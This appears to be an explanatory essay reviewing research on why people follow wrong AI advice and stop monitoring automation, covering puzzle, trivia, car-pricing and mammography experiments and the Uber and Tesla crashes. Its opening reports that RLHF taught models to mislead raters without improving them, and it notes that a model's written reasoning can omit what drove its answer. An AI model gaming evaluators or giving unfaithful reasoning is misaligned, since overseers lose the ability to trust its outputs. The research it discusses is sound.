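AI companies can make this worse without intending to. They commonly train chatbots on human ratings, which reward answers that seem right to the rater, so a chatbot can score better by becoming either more accurate or more persuasive. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving raters only a few minutes to check a model's answers about long texts or computer programs. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones, but the model had not become better at the tasks.

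People are more likely to believe an AI's answer when its explanation is long or confidently worded. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more likely to be right. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which was a better guide to its mistakes than its usual wording.

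An explanation can also look like evidence of careful reasoning even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, points out that a model's written reasoning can leave out features of the question that consistently affected its answer. A user who checks that the reasoning makes sense may therefore miss what produced the answer.

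People's prior beliefs about an AI matter too. According to Snyder, in *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, what people hear about an AI before using it affects their experience of it. In *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, a newsletter piece about his own study, Grawitch reports that people who thought an AI was trustworthy were more inclined to adopt its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were good. His participants had no easy way to check them. The newsletter is thin evidence, but the result is unsurprising, because people who can't judge advice have to go by their opinion of the adviser.

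People's opinion of an AI's competence seems to depend more on how intelligent they think it is than on whether they think it has feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people what mental abilities they thought a chatbot had, then let them revise their answers to questions after seeing its advice. People followed the advice more if they thought the chatbot was more intelligent, and somewhat less if they thought it was more capable of experiences such as emotion. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that an impression of intelligence causes people to accept advice. But it fits the earlier finding that perceived capability strongly affects whether people prefer an AI. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reviewed 287 results and found that an AI's capability, the breadth of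 its expertise and its human likeness all influence whether people accept it.

### When general ability is good evidence

People can often reasonably infer one ability from another. For example, someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. In a side study, Vafa and colleagues used chemistry and logic questions to compare such inferences about people and AI systems. Participants who saw one answer were better at predicting a human's other answers than a language model's. The study covered only two tasks and 15 human test-takers, but it supports the idea that people's rules for judging competence work best on other people.

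Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* warns that if a model's answers resemble human answers on one task, researchers may expect its ability to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks are poor evidence of how models will do on questions outside them. It cites a study in which ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70% when the prompt included irrelevant information. A teacher whose pupil could solve the original problems would expect the added information to cause some trouble, but not nearly that much. Newer models may well cope better with this particular change, but for that older model, performance on the original problems was a poor guide to performance on the altered ones.

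How hard a task is for people is some guide to how well AI will do it. METR's time horizons depend on models doing worse, on average, at tasks that take people longer, and they do. But GPT-5's results varied widely even among tasks of similar length, so an employer who knew only how long a task takes a person could roughly estimate the model's success rate over many such tasks but couldn't reliably predict whether it could do a particular one.

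People's judgments of an AI's competence match its actual capability to some extent. They expected more from models that gave more right answers, and most people who got clear feedback on two kinds of question learned which kind to give the AI. People were much worse at predicting individual failures, which matters more when mistakes are serious.

People are more likely to assume that skill at one task carries over to another when an AI system is general than when it is specialised. IDx-DR only reads photographs of eyes, so a clinic has no other abilities to judge it by. But a lawyer might paste a court judgment into a chatbot, get an excellent summary, and then ask it to find similar cases. A good recipe probably wouldn't have led her to trust it with legal research, because people don't usually generalise between subjects that seem unrelated. Summarising a judgment and finding one both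 look like legal skill, though, and if a trainee did the first well, she would have some reason to trust him with the second. The chatbot was given the text it summarised, but when she asks for similar cases it may make them up.

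## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong, and what reduces it?

In recent experiments, people who asked an AI for help followed about 58% to 80% of its wrong advice. They followed wrong advice least often when researchers paid them for right answers and told them after each question whether their answer was right. Explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

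### Trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Some participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but they didn't have to use it or accept its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Across three experiments, 1,372 people took part in 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person answering one question.

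The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the AI chat answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice.

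Some reports give a lower figure of 73%, which pools all three experiments and so includes people who were paid and got feedback, and who followed wrong advice less often. Shaw told PsyPost that the figure of about 80% comes from the first study and covers only questions on which people opened the chat. The 73% figure has the same restriction, but Osmani's blog post *Cognitive Surrender* omits it, saying that people accepted the wrong answer 73% of the time "on trials where the AI was wrong". If we also count the questions on which people left the chat closed, the first experiment's figure falls to about 42% (0.528 × 0.798).

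| Share of wrong advice followed | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | First experiment, chat opened |
| 73.2% | All experiments and conditions, chat opened |
| About 42% | First experiment, chat opened or not |

These figures don't measure how often the AI changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't ask for a first answer and many people would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate. Wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by 14.3 per 100 questions, and people opened the chat on 53 of those 100. If the advice did no harm while the chat was closed, that is a loss of about 27 right answers per 100 questions on which people opened it. So of every 80 wrong answers that people took from the AI, about 27, or roughly a third, replaced a right answer, and the others would probably have been wrong without it.

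Shaw and Nave call following wrong advice "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their data don't fully support that label, because someone who worked through the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer would also count as having surrendered. Their results on confidence don't have this problem. People with the chat were more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), even though half the advice was wrong, and their confidence didn't clearly fall as they received more wrong answers.

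Trust was also a stronger predictor here than in the workplace survey, where it barely predicted how often employees used AI. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so a helpful chat may also have raised their trust.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can often say so, and a bank clerk or a doctor can pass the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank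 or say they didn't know.

The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model. In later studies, they saw one of three of its recorded answers, either on request or, in Study 4, automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

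| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped declining to answer when they had AI advice. In the unpaid part of Study 3, wrong answers rose from about 41 to 88 per 100 questions. About 30 of the extra 47 were on questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered, and 17 were on questions they would have got right.

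Many people seem to have copied the AI. Only two of the AI's 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, at least partly matched what the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without pay, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With pay, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the paid groups, but in the unpaid groups confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI.

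### Was it a mistake to follow the AI?

The main objection to both studies is that the researchers made the AI much worse than participants had reason to expect. It was wrong half the time in one study and almost always in the other, and nobody warned them. Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, even though it means following its occasional mistakes.

A high rate of following wrong AI advice is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, a person is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and the person wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases, and the person is right and the AI wrong in a share *h*(1 − *a*). The first share is larger whenever *a* is greater than *h*. In that case, a person who knows only *a* and *h* should follow the AI every time the two disagree, which means accepting all of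 its wrong advice.

The puzzle results partly support this objection. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, they would break even when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8,

which gives *a* = 0.36. Access to the chat would have helped them on average as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time. Even with advice no better than a coin toss, they got about 51% right, compared with 46% without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

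But people can do better than this if they can check the case in front of them, and the puzzles are easy to check, since anyone can add 10 cents to $1.10. The puzzle study is therefore good evidence that many people skip an easy check when little depends on it, though it is poor evidence about lawyers or engineers, who have more to lose but may need hours to check an answer.

The film questions are harder to check without watching the film. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI couldn't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. With 10 cents to win or lose, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the paid participants with AI were about 74% confident on average. Answering was the right choice given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the AI's answers. In Study 3,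 paid participants lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

The film study shows that a confident wrong answer can remove people's doubts about a subject they know little about, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 and two other widely used models often got the film questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. Nobody has tested whether people reject advice as rarely when it is usually right. If they do, the harm would be smaller because they would receive fewer wrong answers. A person who follows 80% of wrong advice accepts 40 wrong answers per 100 from an AI that is right half the time, but 4 per 100 from one that is right 95% of the time.

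### Deadlines, pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's second puzzle experiment tested whether a deadline makes people follow wrong advice more often, as it should if they follow it because they haven't stopped to think. Half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chat, the deadline lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with a deadline followed 72.3% of wrong advice, about the same as the 74.6% among people without one. The deadline seems to have reduced how much right advice people followed, from 80.3% to 67.4%, though the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. When they pooled all three experiments, time pressure did raise the odds that people would follow wrong advice rather than correct it, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from 3% to almost tenfold.

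The third puzzle experiment, with 450 people online, tested pay and feedback. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right, AI advice right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
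| Right, AI advice wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

A good remedy should help people tell right advice from wrong, and this one did. People rejected about twice as much wrong advice as before and followed slightly more of the right advice.

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles generally, but there is no sign that they reduced the loss of accuracy caused by wrong advice. Compared with how the same people did alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without pay or feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by about 19 points in the other group (from 64.2% to 45.5%). Each person answered only one question without the chat, so the difference between these two losses could be chance.

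The experiment also didn't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Pay may have made people try harder, while feedback showed them that this particular AI was often wrong. An employer can reward accuracy, but can't give immediate feedback on a loan decision when a default could take years.

In the film study, Marcoccia and colleagues offered pay without feedback, which helped a little. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, people with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the 6 questions instead of 5.3. They declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of pay on how often people declined, but found no evidence that it did. Ten cents is a small stake, and larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation might do more. The researchers cite earlier work in which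 people were less likely to rely on automation uncritically when they were held accountable for accuracy.

### Explanations and agreement

Many designers hope that people will spot bad advice if they can see how the AI arrived at it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants all had some experience with used cars, but none were professional dealers. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

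Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other on specifications such as age and mileage. Others saw written explanations, and some saw both the partial verdicts and the explanations.

| Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
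| Plus partial verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

As the display became richer, people made more correct decisions but rejected less of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rose because they became more willing to agree with the AI, which was right three times in four. Everyone would have been more accurate still by accepting every verdict. A company that measured only accuracy would wrongly think the richer display had improved people's judgment.

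When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

Agreement between two sources is often good evidence. Suppose two experts are each right about 75% of prices, and reasonable and excessive prices are equally common. If the experts judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

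0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%.

If one expert is right 75% of the time and a second just copies the first, the answer they share still has a 75% chance of being right. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping sources as independent. The two partial verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. The researchers had also selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

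People acted as if agreement made the AI more reliable, as correlation neglect would predict. Mishra and colleagues don't claim that it was the cause, because agreement might have reassured people in some other way. Nobody had told the participants that the agreement was uninformative, and without feedback they couldn't find out. But the researchers cite earlier work in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count. A company that shows staff three matching answers from one model may therefore get them to agree with it much more often without giving them better reason to.

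Explanations worked slightly better than partial verdicts in this experiment. Averaged over the two kinds of display, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added nothing further, and an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors.

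The explanations in the car experiment described the AI's reasoning but gave people no new facts about the car. An explanation is more useful if people can use it to test the answer. For example, anyone can check that "the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05, and together they cost $1.10", and the same sum would expose the wrong answer. Inconsistencies within an explanation can also help. In one study the researchers cite, they made people rely less on the AI specifically when it was wrong.

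### Confidence scores and answering first

An AI could also tell people how sure it is of each answer. Suppose an AI is right about 75 of 100 cases and marks 30 as doubtful, including 15 of its 25 errors. A clerk who is right 60% of the time decides those 30 cases and gets 18 right, where the AI would have got 15. Together they get 78 right. If the AI had picked the 30 cases at random, it would have got about 22 or 23 of them right, and the clerk's 18 would have lowered the total to about 70. Confidence scores from some of the agents in the Princeton reliability study would have been little better than random for choosing which cases to hand over.

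The clerk also has to know something the AI doesn't. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but this alone didn't make their decisions more accurate. If the clerk and the AI find the same cases hard, she may get fewer than 18 of the doubtful ones right.

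Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to do this. People had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff who can choose their own software may pick the version that protects them least.

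Making people ask for advice is probably not enough to stop them from following wrong advice. In the puzzle study, people had to ask for advice, and they still followed most of the wrong advice they got. In the film study, unpaid people rarely declined the advice, whether they had to request it (2%) or it appeared automatically (1%).

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is more promising, because they can then compare the advice with their own answer. Most experiments on appropriate reliance already do this, so people whose software shows the advice straight away may accept more wrong advice than the participants did.

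### When a person and an AI do better together

All these remedies assume that a person can improve on the AI by rejecting its mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together also produced worse results for making decisions than for creating content, such as text or images.

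This is a stricter test than asking whether AI helps people, because a person can do much better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

The car experiment shows how that happens. With the richest display, people rejected the AI's advice in about 26 of every 100 decisions. They corrected a mistake in 9 of those and introduced one in the other 17. As a result, they got about 67 decisions right, compared with 75 for the AI alone. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer improves on the AI only if more than half of the advice she rejects is wrong. In this experiment, about a third was. A company that later learns the right answers can calculate this share for its own reviewers.

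## Do people stop catching errors as a system becomes more reliable?

People usually catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more reliable, at least when they have other work to do at the same time. Fewer errors may still get through in total, because a more reliable system makes fewer of them.

In the advice experiments, the AI was wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Staff who supervise a reliable system may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and their attention and skills can fade in that time.

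### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, is the classic account of the problem. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are slow and make mistakes. But the operators keep whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over if it fails.

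People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, and found that people can copy numbers without taking them in. The computer may also weigh more factors, and work faster, than the operator can follow, so she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

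Taking over manual control is harder still. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and then can't tell whether a fault or his own corrections are making the readings swing. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, whereas someone responding to an alarm may have seconds. And he needs more skill than on a normal day, because something has probably gone wrong.

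The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the systems depended on skills the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

### Catching what the automation misses

Bainbridge didn't measure how much worse people become at monitoring. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator over four half-hour sessions (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for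 the others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at catching its misses than people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were evidently able to monitor it but paid it less attention when they also had to fly a plane. The sessions lasted only half an hour, which may have been too short to show the effect of Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

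This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people monitor less well as reliability rises. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested this in two studies, again with people who flew by hand while monitoring aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worst when the displays were hard to interpret. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same two studies. In it, Bailey also found that people who said they trusted automation more monitored less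 well overall.

Performance also varies with how much of the work a machine does, which is separate from how reliable the machine is. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from software that sorts information to software that chooses an action and carries it out. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). These correlations measure how consistently the experiments pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were.

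Both correlations were stronger in the six experiments where the more automated system chose an action and the less automated one only analysed information. They were 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence than the first, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. People who still choose the actions themselves probably perform better when they have to take over because they know more about what is going on.

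The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose parts interact in unexpected ways. The direction of the effect is probably right, but a detection rate from a desktop flight simulator can't be assumed to hold in a hospital.

### The errors that get through

Let *r* be the share of cases a system gets right, and *d* the share of its errors that people catch. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is

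(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose a hospital's software reads 90% of scans correctly and doctors catch 80% of its errors. Errors get through on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0% of scans. If an upgrade raises the software's accuracy to 95% but the doctors relax and catch only 30% of its errors, the figure rises to 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, even though the software makes half as many errors.

| Software is right | Doctors catch | Errors that get through |
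|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0% | 1.0% |

A small improvement in the software can therefore do harm that a large improvement would undo, because doctors may relax while they are still needed to catch errors. At 95%, the hospital is better off than before only if doctors still catch more than 60% of the errors. Above 98%, it is better off even if they catch none, because the software alone makes fewer errors than the old software and the doctors together let through.

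Even good doctors may catch few of the software's errors if both find the same scans hard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a person and an AI working in parallel fail only when both miss the same hazard, so even a mediocre AI can make the pair much safer if its errors differ from the person's. The paper argues that accuracy of only 60% to 70% is not a good reason to dismiss an AI system as unsafe.

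Arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose an inspector misses 10% of hazards and an AI misses 35%. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 3.5%. But if the inspector relies on the AI and starts to miss 30%, the pair misses 10.5%, slightly more than he missed alone. The paper acknowledges that complacency could reduce the benefit. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that aids less than about 70% to 75% reliable can make people perform worse than they would with no aid.

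### Recruiters with a better AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua (2022), found this kind of harm among professionals. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs. Some worked without AI, and others got recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random.

Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the AI's recommendation automatically. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it over time. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, which makes sense because they had the most to contribute when they paid attention.

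Athey and colleagues had predicted that a better AI could discourage effort, and it did so here among professional recruiters. But neither AI was close to perfect, so the result falls in the range where, under the formula, an improvement can do harm. It doesn't suggest that recruiters would do worse with an AI that was almost always right. The recruiters were also assessing CVs for a researcher and would never work with anyone they recommended.

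### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Bainbridge's other worry was that people lose skills they don't use. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software at the end of 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before the centres adopted it and the three months after.

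Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they weren't trainees who had never learned the skill.

A before-and-after comparison can't show by itself that AI makes doctors worse, though many news reports took the study as proof that it does. The centres also became busier. The study covers 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 done with AI, and hurried doctors may find less. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it arrived. A heavier workload or healthier patients would explain why the later detection rates were lower both with and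 without the AI. Dependence on the AI could also explain this, if the software made up for only part of what the doctors had lost.

Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off, which would be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. For now, hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors do without AI, but they can't use this study to predict how much skill doctors will lose.

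### Cars that need someone to watch them

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard, but she was looking down, distracted by her phone, until about a second before the crash.

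The investigators said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but they also blamed Uber for not dealing with complacency. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

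Tesla asked the public to do similar work without training. Its Autopilot software controlled the car's steering and speed, but the driver had to stay ready to take over. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation in which it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving the software would do.

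These figures don't show whether Autopilot made crashes more common, because the agency didn't compare them with the miles people drove with and without it. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) write that earlier experiments on how partial automation affects drivers had mixed results, with some showing that drivers look away from the road much more often.

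Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention partly by sensing force on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out that drivers can fool such a system by hanging an object on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings. Crashes continued, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was enough.

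Tesla's more capable software has had the same problem. In October 2025, the agency began investigating about 2.9 million cars after reports that Full Self-Driving, which also needed a driver's supervision, had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and directed buyers to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If the newer system makes mistakes less often, its drivers will have even less practice at catching them. Waymo's driverless taxis avoid this problem because nobody inside has to watch the road, but their software has to be safe enough on its own.

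### When is it sensible to stop looking?

People have limited attention, and when they stop checking a system that is nearly always right, they can use that attention elsewhere. In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) use attention as the main explanation for why people stop monitoring automation and why they follow its bad advice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* likewise notes that people often rely on automation they know to be flawed because it frees them for other tasks. The flight simulator results fit this explanation, since people monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

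The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling people complacent merely because they had missed a failure. An operator with ten dials can't look at all of them at once, so even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To show that she was complacent, we would need to establish how often she should have looked at each dial, which few experiments do, and then show that she looked less often.

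As in the invoice example, a check is worth less when the system makes fewer errors. If a check is worth three times its cost when the system is right 90% of the time, it is worth 1.5 times its cost at 95% and 0.3 times its cost at 99%. Skipping the check is therefore a sensible way to save effort at 99% but a mistake at 95%, even though people may feel equally sure in both cases that nothing will go wrong.

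You can't easily tell from experience which of these situations you are in. A commuter who has made 200 trips without a problem can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5% per trip. Experience is almost useless for judging very reliable systems. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. If such a system actually failed 100 times as often, once in 100,000 hours, about 45% of operators would still never see a failure in a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year.

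The loss may also fall on someone else, as with the landlord who screens tenants. A driver who looks away to answer a message gets the whole benefit, while a pedestrian may bear most of the risk. Better information about the system's reliability therefore wouldn't be enough to make drivers watch the road as much as they should.

People sometimes lose vigilance involuntarily. If Bainbridge was right that nobody can watch an uneventful display for hours, a company that gives someone that job is relying on a safeguard it doesn't have. Telling her to try harder, or prosecuting her afterwards, won't make her able to do it.

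A company can measure how well its staff still notice errors by planting some and counting how many they catch. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. If staff catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true rate for such errors is probably between 22% and 40%, and the company can use that range in the formula instead of a guess. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the rate will be misleading. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staff are less likely to lose trust if they know that the company plants some of the errors and removes any planted ones they miss before they can hurt anyone.

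## Does reliance on AI in medicine follow how well it works?

Reliance on AI in medicine only loosely follows how well it works. In experiments, doctors have accepted wrong suggestions and disregarded right ones. Hundreds of hospitals installed a warning system before independent researchers found that it worked badly.

Medicine has better evidence than most fields on whether reliance follows reliability, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows which answer was right, and researchers can plant errors to see who catches them. Doctors can compare an AI's answer with their own, but patients often don't have one to compare. When a hospital installs a system, that one decision affects thousands of cases.

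### Doctors who accept wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results.

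| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The right suggestions presumably helped, so the radiologists might have scored well below 80% on their own. The AI also went from ten right suggestions in a row to almost one wrong in three, a sharper drop than most hospitals would see, except perhaps after a faulty update.

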